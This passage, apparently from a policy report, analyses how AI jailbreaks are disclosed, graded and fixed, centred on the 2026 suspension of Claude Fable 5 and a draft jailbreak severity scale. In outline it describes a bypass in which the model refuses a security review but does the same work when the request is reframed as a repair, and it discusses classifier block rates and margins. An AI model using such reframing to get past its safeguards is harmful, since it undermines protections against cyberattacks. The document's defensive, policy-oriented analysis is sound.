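Waiting for the slowest company also gives somebody else more time to find the bypass. If Halden's jailbreak is rediscovered once every 90 days on average, as assumed, there is a 39% chance that somebody else finds it within 45 days. A sensible compromise would be to publish each company's progress on schedule and withhold the attack category until the last company has finished or a longer time limit expires.

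They also want companies to publish their grading rules in enough detail for an expert to predict whether a finding qualifies as severe. A participant could then point to the rule the company misapplied. This seems fairly safe for cyberattacks. But an attacker might learn which steps matter from a detailed rubric for biological weapons, so a company would have to share part of it only with vetted reviewers.

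Published rules don't help much if the company alone applies them. Barton-Cooper and Gleave would let researchers appeal to an independent expert. If the company's leaders overruled the expert, that would appear in published statistics. *Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee, 2024) had already proposed an independent panel to rule on disputes and automated checks of reported flaws.

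In the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave would give most of this work to an independent clearing house modelled on CERT/CC. It would:

- accept reports all year from researchers whose identity it had checked
- grade them by one standard, with help from outside specialists
- notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at the same time, under an embargo
- publish regular statistics for each model, including the time to fix

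A researcher could then submit one report instead of five, and no company could suppress it. But the clearing house would hold a collection of working jailbreaks for the most capable models, which criminals and hostile governments would want to steal. The clearing house's independence would also need protection, since Barton-Cooper and Gleave expect the participating companies to fund the rewards. CERT/CC has much of its influence because it can publish without a company's agreement. A clearing house that needed permission to release its statistics would have little influence over companies that were slow to act.

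### What FLARE-AI and the Frontier Model Forum already do

Some of the tools needed for sharing reports already exist. FLARE-AI, an open-source tool from researchers at MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and other institutions, lets a person write one report and send it to several recipients. The person first states whether the flaw has already caused harm, whether someone with bad intentions could use it, and whether it involves child sexual abuse material. These answers determine the rest of the form. Only six fields are compulsory, compared with up to 20 on the form used by CISA, the US cybersecurity agency.

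The tool then produces a report in a standard format that recipients' software can read. The person can just download the report or send it to any of dozens of developers, security agencies and incident databases. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, the recipient can fix the flaw itself or coordinate disclosure among the companies affected. By default, FLARE-AI keeps no copy on its servers, which avoids creating one large store of jailbreaks.

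FLARE-AI covers reporting, the first step, and leaves the others to the recipients. It doesn't confirm that a jailbreak works, grade it, set an embargo or make anyone respond. Its developers consulted 49 experts, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but giving advice on the form didn't commit those companies to fixing the flaws reported through it. MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes the website as a demo. Longpre and colleagues leave to future research the question of whether the tool leads to more reports or faster repairs.

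Developers can also tell each other about jailbreaks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has arranged an information-sharing agreement among its members, which include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Barton-Cooper and Gleave ask the companies to use the agreement heavily and publish how much they use it. Longpre and colleagues found little evidence that developers share reports with competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly have the same weakness. But they mainly studied reporting forms and their policies, so they could easily have missed private exchanges between members.

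Sharing between companies matters most for universal jailbreaks, which *Policy Pulse* (2026), a newsletter about vulnerability disclosure, calls "coordination problems, not single-vendor bugs". A rival that learns only the category of jailbreak can start testing its own model. If it also gets the prompts, it can train a classifier on them, but it could also use them to attack the first company's product if the fix was incomplete. The companies therefore need to trust each other's security as well as intentions.

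### Time to fix as a published figure

No leading developer appears to publish how long it usually takes to fix a jailbreak. OpenAI and Anthropic give no such figure on their bounty pages, and in August 2026 Barton-Cooper and Gleave described the speed of companies' responses as opaque to policymakers and the public. Outsiders can sometimes work out the longest a fix could have taken from other dates. SecureBio sent OpenAI its preliminary findings on GPT-6.2 Astra on 30 October and published on 2 December, after receiving a corrected version, so the correction took at most 33 days.

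A regular figure would give customers a reason to prefer companies that respond quickly, and would let readers check Google's claim that repairs are slow. Attackers would learn which companies are slow, but little about how long a particular jailbreak will last, because they don't know when somebody else will report it.

Halden could also easily make the figure look better than it should. Suppose it receives ten valid reports, fixes seven after 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 10 days, and still has three open after 90 days. The average for the seven fixed reports is 5.4 days. If Halden counts the open reports at their current age, the average for all ten is 30.8 days and will keep rising. The median for all ten is 7 days, and it would stay there even if Halden never fixed the other three. Halden would have to publish the number of open reports and their ages alongside any average.

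The start and end dates matter just as much. If Halden measures from the day it confirms a jailbreak, a report it never answers, as happened with Barton-Cooper's to SpaceXAI, won't be counted. If it measures to the day the reported prompts fail, it can report a short time by blocking those prompts and leaving close variants open. A more useful measure would run from the day the report arrived to the day an independent tester tried new variants and found that they no longer worked.

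## Grading severity and the suspension of Claude Fable 5

How fast a company should fix a bypass depends on how serious it is. In June 2026, Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how serious one bypass was, and Claude Fable 5 went offline for more than two weeks.

### From launch to shutdown and back

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on Tuesday 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its defensive cybersecurity programme. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites unnamed sources who said that Amazon called Trump administration officials on Thursday evening about a report by Amazon researchers who had got past Fable 5's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning, according to the same article.

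There are conflicting accounts of Friday 12 June. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early that day trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said the company got a call at 1 p.m. that gave it 90 minutes to take both models down but no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. Anthropic received an order from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that barred all foreign nationals from using either model without a licence, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. Anthropic couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

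The Commerce Department had never used this legal power before, according to an expert cited in Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Other experts doubted that the power applied, because customers use such models remotely and the export rules don't control remote access.

On 26 June the government allowed some American organisations to use Mythos 5 again. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, after Anthropic trained a new classifier, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

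### What each side said

In a letter seen by Reuters, Lutnick cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science and technology advisers, gave a fuller account on X the next day. He wrote that a trusted partner had broken the guardrails separating Fable 5 from the unrestricted cyber abilities of Mythos, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). The administration then asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and he refused. Sacks found it hard to see how a bypass that lets someone operate a cyberweapon could be anything but serious.

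An Amazon spokesperson said only that governments often ask for the company's advice on security risks and that it doesn't discuss those conversations. On the eve of Fable 5's return, Amazon's cloud division, AWS, published *Safely Releasing Frontier Models to Customers*, a post by its security chief, Amy Herzog. She wrote that Amazon's red team had worked with Anthropic to improve the safeguards, and that the safeguards' most important purpose was to keep adversaries from doing "deep vulnerability research". The post doesn't describe the June finding or grade its severity. Neither side can easily rely on Amazon's account, since the company has invested billions in Anthropic and sells access to its models.

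Anthropic's account changed slightly. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, said the technique had found a few minor vulnerabilities that were already known. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence, but the company had reviewed a report it believed was the basis for the order. On 30 June, Anthropic confirmed that the report came from Amazon researchers and added that in one case Fable 5 had written code showing how to exploit a vulnerability. This is more serious than the first statement suggested, even if weaker models could have produced the same code.

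The Wall Street Journal, summarised in The Next Web's *Amazon's CEO reportedly triggered the government crackdown* (2026), reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the matter to the Treasury Secretary. A source told Semafor that the White House also suspected a China-linked group of accessing Mythos. Anthropic replied that officials had not raised this when they discussed the jailbreak. The reported number of jailbreaks also grew. Axios reported calls from at least five other companies, and two weeks later CNAS wrote that researchers at Amazon and "several other companies" had jailbroken the model. On 12 June, Anthropic understood that the government had received one jailbreak.

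### Whether the bypass was minor

Anthropic's main argument was that the bypass gave an attacker nothing new. It gave other models the same work and found that many less capable ones, including its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. All eight models it lists, even the small and cheap Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

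Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the paper at Anthropic's request and thought she was the only outside expert who had. In her company's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, she writes that the researchers used open-source code with known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its output into scripts that test whether a repair works. Moussouris says this is ordinary defensive work, not a bypass.

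The technique in Amazon's report does seem to be a bypass, because Fable 5 refused a request and then did much the same work when the researchers described it differently. The choice of test code matters a great deal in judging how serious the bypass was. If the flaws in the code were easy to find, a weaker model would find them too, and the comparison would favour Anthropic no matter what else the technique could get Fable 5 to do. Anthropic's tests show that the answers in Amazon's report were unremarkable, but not what Fable 5 would have found if someone had used the same technique on difficult code.

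A fairly simple test could show whether the officials were right to worry about the barrier between Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Testers could use the reported technique to have Fable 5 work on programs with flaws that Mythos 5 can find and weaker models can't. If Fable 5 does as well as Mythos 5, the officials were right. If the classifiers step in as the work gets harder, or if Fable 5 finds only the easy flaws, Anthropic was right. Anthropic says the technique "did not expose" any abilities unique to Mythos, but reports no test of this kind.

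The two sides were also judging different things, Anthropic the model's output and the officials the safeguards meant to block it. Fortune (2026) reports that the argument about other models did not persuade the officials, and one official told Axios that those models were not national security threats because they fell below the level of Mythos. On that view, GPT-5.5's capabilities have little bearing on the seriousness of a hole in Fable 5's safeguards.

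Most outside experts who commented publicly sided with Anthropic. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, which had nearly 150 signatures according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories argued that models of this class are good at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", according to CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. They know how defenders use these models, but Moussouris says her colleagues hadn't read the paper, so the signatures add little to her own reading of what Amazon found.

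Independent support for the government's grading is harder to find. Senator Mark Warner told CyberScoop that export restrictions on advanced models may sometimes be justified, but he wanted clear rules and questioned whether hostility to Anthropic had motivated this restriction. Sacks denied that it was connected to the administration's earlier disputes with the company. CNAS did not take a position on the severity.

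Anthropic's other objection is stronger than its argument about weaker models. It warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would stop nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every developer. UK AISI has broken every system it tested, including Fable 5 on single requests, so a rule of "no known bypass" would leave nothing on the market. The government would need a severity threshold, and in June it had not published one.

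### What "over 99%" covers

The new classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report in over 99% of cases. Anthropic adds that in a very small fraction of cases the model may still give some information, but not in enough detail to help an attacker.

This is the block rate for one technique, measured on a classifier that Anthropic had trained to stop that technique. It resembles OpenAI's 0% for the repaired attack on GPT-5.6. Measuring a general bypass rate would require a range of attacks, preferably ones the developer hadn't seen. Anthropic also doesn't say how many cases there were, or whether they were copies of Amazon's prompts or new attempts at the same idea. As with Halden's retrained classifier, only success in blocking new attempts would mean much.

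Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) states that CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, independently verified the figure. Anthropic's post, which is the source of the figure, reports only CAISI's general praise for the safeguards.

When the new classifier blocks a request, Opus 4.8 answers instead. Anthropic lists Opus 4.8 among the models that could find the same flaws and write the same demonstration, so if the bypass was as minor as Anthropic says, blocking it protects almost nobody. The new classifier is worth having only if people could have used the technique to do something Opus 4.8 can't.

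### The price in harmless requests

Anthropic says the new classifier flags harmless requests more often during routine coding and debugging but gives no figure for this, so the 99% is hard to judge.

When attacks are rare, even a classifier with a small error rate can block mostly harmless requests. Suppose one coding request in 10,000 uses the technique, and the classifier blocks 99% of those and 0.5% of the harmless ones. Out of a million requests, it would block 99 that use the technique and about 5,000 harmless ones, so about 98% of the blocked requests would be harmless.

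Some of this is deliberate. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four classes:

- prohibited uses, such as ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as developing exploits or testing a network by breaking into it
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other models can already find
- benign work, such as debugging or installing patches

The classifiers should block everything in the first two classes. The safety margin lies mostly in the low-risk class, where Anthropic expects to allow many requests but still blocks a large fraction. Anthropic made the margin much larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier launch.

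Anthropic places Amazon's finding inside this margin, which seems fair for the repairs. The exploit demonstration fits less well, because Anthropic lists exploit development as high-risk and says it blocks the automatic generation of exploits. One could defend the demonstration as a script for testing a patch rather than a weapon, though the code for the two may be nearly the same.

A wide safety margin also makes jailbreak counts harder to interpret. The more harmless requests a company blocks, the more ways there are to bypass its safeguards without obtaining anything dangerous. A cautious company could therefore have more reported jailbreaks than a careless one, with most of them trivial.

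Moussouris doubts that any classifier can solve the problem behind the Amazon finding, because a model has to find a flaw before it can repair it. Her July post is titled "Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders". Resilient Cyber's writer ran into the margin while preparing the article on severity scores, when a request to Fable 5 for recent research on jailbreaks set off a classifier and Opus 4.8 took over.

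### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the June dispute on the lack of a shared way to grade jailbreaks. In early July it published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, which it was developing with its Glasswing partners. The scale is modeled on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which rates software flaws from 0 to 10. Under CJS, a grader scores each jailbreak on four axes.

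| Axis | What it measures | Scores low | Scores high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | How far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, including other models | Other tools can do the same | Expert-level output, or a large gain in speed for experts |
| Breadth | How many targets and attack tasks the same technique works on | A single vulnerability | Many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | How much effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into an attack | Skilled prompting and many retries | Works on the first or second try |
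| Discoverability | How easily an attacker can get hold of the technique | Months of specialist work, or a trusted reporter keeps it secret | Already public |

The sum of the four scores gives a level from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times as serious as the one below. If capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a public prompt that switches off safe behaviour across many attack tasks, which gets CJS-4, and help with a database attack found in common tutorials, which gets CJS-0.

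A grader may raise the calculated level but may not lower it. Anthropic gives three possible reasons for raising it: the jailbreak has produced something dangerous in itself, such as an unknown critical flaw in widely used software; nobody can fix it soon; or it combines with other open jailbreaks into something worse. The rule prevents a company from overriding a high total with a lower level, but it doesn't prevent the company from scoring the axes too low to begin with.

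Anthropic's worked example is Log4Shell, a flaw in a logging component used in a vast number of programs, which became public in December 2021. If a jailbroken model had found it that month, when Anthropic assumes no other tool could have, the capability gain would have been large and the level high. The same finding today would have zero gain and a level of zero, because every scanner now detects the flaw.

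That is sensible for grading one particular answer, but it works less well for grading the technique. A model that can work out Log4Shell from the code alone, without having read about it, might also find the next flaw of that kind, which no scanner detects yet. A careful researcher will test a jailbreak on old flaws, as Amazon's team did, since finding new ones creates new dangers. Such a test almost automatically gets a zero if it is graded by its output. To show a higher capability gain, the researcher would have to use the jailbreak to find something dangerous.

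The grade for the Amazon finding depends heavily on capability gain. If Anthropic is right about the weaker models, capability gain is zero and the other three axes don't matter. If a grader gives it even one point, the other axes count too, and some could score high because the method was simple and newspapers had described it. If the scale had been in place in June, Anthropic and the government would presumably have disagreed about the capability gain score instead of the whole finding. That would have been some progress, because they could then have run the test on difficult code.

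### Publication raises the score

Publishing a technique makes it more severe on the scale because discoverability is one of the four axes. If the finder of Halden's jailbreak posts it online, the total may move up a level even though the model's behavior has not changed.

Counting discoverability makes sense for deciding what to fix first, because a jailbreak that thousands of people can copy is more urgent than one known to a single tester. But when companies publish the grades, a company that binds its testers to secrecy will report lower severities than one that lets them publish, even if the jailbreaks are identical. Halden could also cite the higher score as a reason to refuse permission to publish, long after the jailbreak is fixed. Publishing the four scores separately would largely solve this, because readers could then leave out discoverability when they compare companies.

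The axis also gives no clear score for the Amazon case. In the draft, a technique so easy to find that it might as well be public gets the full score, and a technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets 0. Amazon's technique arguably fit both descriptions before the news broke. A programmer might find it by accident, by asking for a repair instead of a review, so one reporter's silence offered little protection. A better rule would score how soon somebody else is likely to find the technique, and treat the reporter's silence as a reason to act quickly.

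### Who does the scoring

Anthropic proposed to use the scale to decide how it responds to reports. For the worst jailbreaks, it promises to start on preliminary countermeasures immediately "upon confirmation of severity", so the promise takes effect only once someone has confirmed the grade. Barton-Cooper and Gleave's complaint that developers contest the severity of findings applies here, because a developer can close a case by scoring capability gain at zero.

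Resilient Cyber compares a scale run by AI companies to letting software vendors rate the flaws in their own products, and favors moving it to an industry body such as OWASP, a nonprofit for software security. OWASP is already developing AIVSS, a broader system for scoring weaknesses in AI. The writer has an interest in AIVSS as a founding member of the project, but Anthropic, Amazon's cloud division and NIST are also represented in it.

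CNAS would give the work to two government agencies, CAISI and the National Security Agency, which would reproduce each jailbreak, try it on models from across the industry and grade it. This would avoid the developer's conflict of interest, and government testers could compare models that a single company can't fully access. But in June the government was a party to the dispute and had quarrelled with the company before, so graders would need protection from officials as well as from developers. According to Fortune (2026), an administration official dismissed Moussouris as a "radical Democrat".

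CNAS also proposes four axes of its own. Three roughly match Anthropic's, but the fourth, depth, measures whether a jailbreak works for a single answer, a conversation or a long task in which the model acts by itself. UK AISI's result on Fable 5 depended on depth, since its testers soon got single answers but could not reliably complete long attacks. Anthropic's scale could reflect that difference only indirectly, perhaps under ease of weaponization.

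Neither scheme accounts for where the model is running. Resilient Cyber points out that the same jailbreak matters far more in a model that can change a company's live systems than in a customer service chatbot. The article also says CVSS disappointed its users. Its severity scores don't show whether attackers are using a flaw, and the US government no longer bases its own repair deadlines on them. Attacks should be easier to detect on hosted models, because the developer can search its own traffic for attempts.

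### Whether anyone can check the baseline

Outsiders can verify a capability gain only by repeating the comparison behind it. Anyone can buy access to GPT-5.5 or download Kimi K2.7, but outsiders also need the code that Amazon's researchers used and the answers that Fable 5 gave, and Anthropic has published neither. The flaws in the code were already known or planted, so releasing it after the fix would probably do little harm.

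They would also need to know how often the weaker models succeeded. Anthropic says these models "could identify" the vulnerabilities, which might mean every time or once in many tries. A model that finds a flaw in only one run out of ten has a 96% chance of finding it at least once in 30 runs, but somebody must then read 30 lists of suspected flaws and discard the false ones. The draft lowers a jailbreak's capability gain if an expert has to sort good output from bad, and the baseline models' results should be adjusted in the same way.

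The baseline also shifts in developers' favor. Each time a company releases a stronger model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every comparable model add less capability beyond what is already available. Five of the eight models on Anthropic's list were its own (four earlier Opus and Sonnet models, and Haiku 4.5). A jailbreak graded severe in the spring can count as minor by autumn even if nobody has fixed it, so a published grade needs a date and a list of the models used for comparison.

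### Biology and the draft's later use

The scale covers only cyberattacks, and extending it to biological weapons would take more than new examples. The Log4Shell reasoning depends on defenders catching up. By the time every scanner can find a software flaw, most careful organisations have also patched it, so the score and the danger fall together. A dangerous pathogen doesn't become less dangerous as more people learn how to make it, so capability gain would drop towards zero while the risk to the public grew.

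Breadth scores would also mislead in biology. The draft scale gives a technique 0 for breadth if it works on only one vulnerability, but help with a single biological agent could be enough for a catastrophe. Graders also couldn't test the output by running it on a spare computer, as they would an exploit, so they would have to rely on expert opinion or harmless stand-in tasks. And a public list of the models that can already give a certain kind of biological help would show attackers which ones to use. CNAS's axes don't assume cyberattacks, but graders using them would face most of the same difficulties.

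At the end of November 2026, Anthropic still described the scale on its page as an early draft, and no other developer appears to have adopted it. In the post that accompanied Fable 5's return, Herzog thanked Anthropic for a "first structure for issue severity and response" but did not commit Amazon to using it. Anthropic itself has at least used the name of the scale's top level, in its September statement about "critical severity" jailbreaks.
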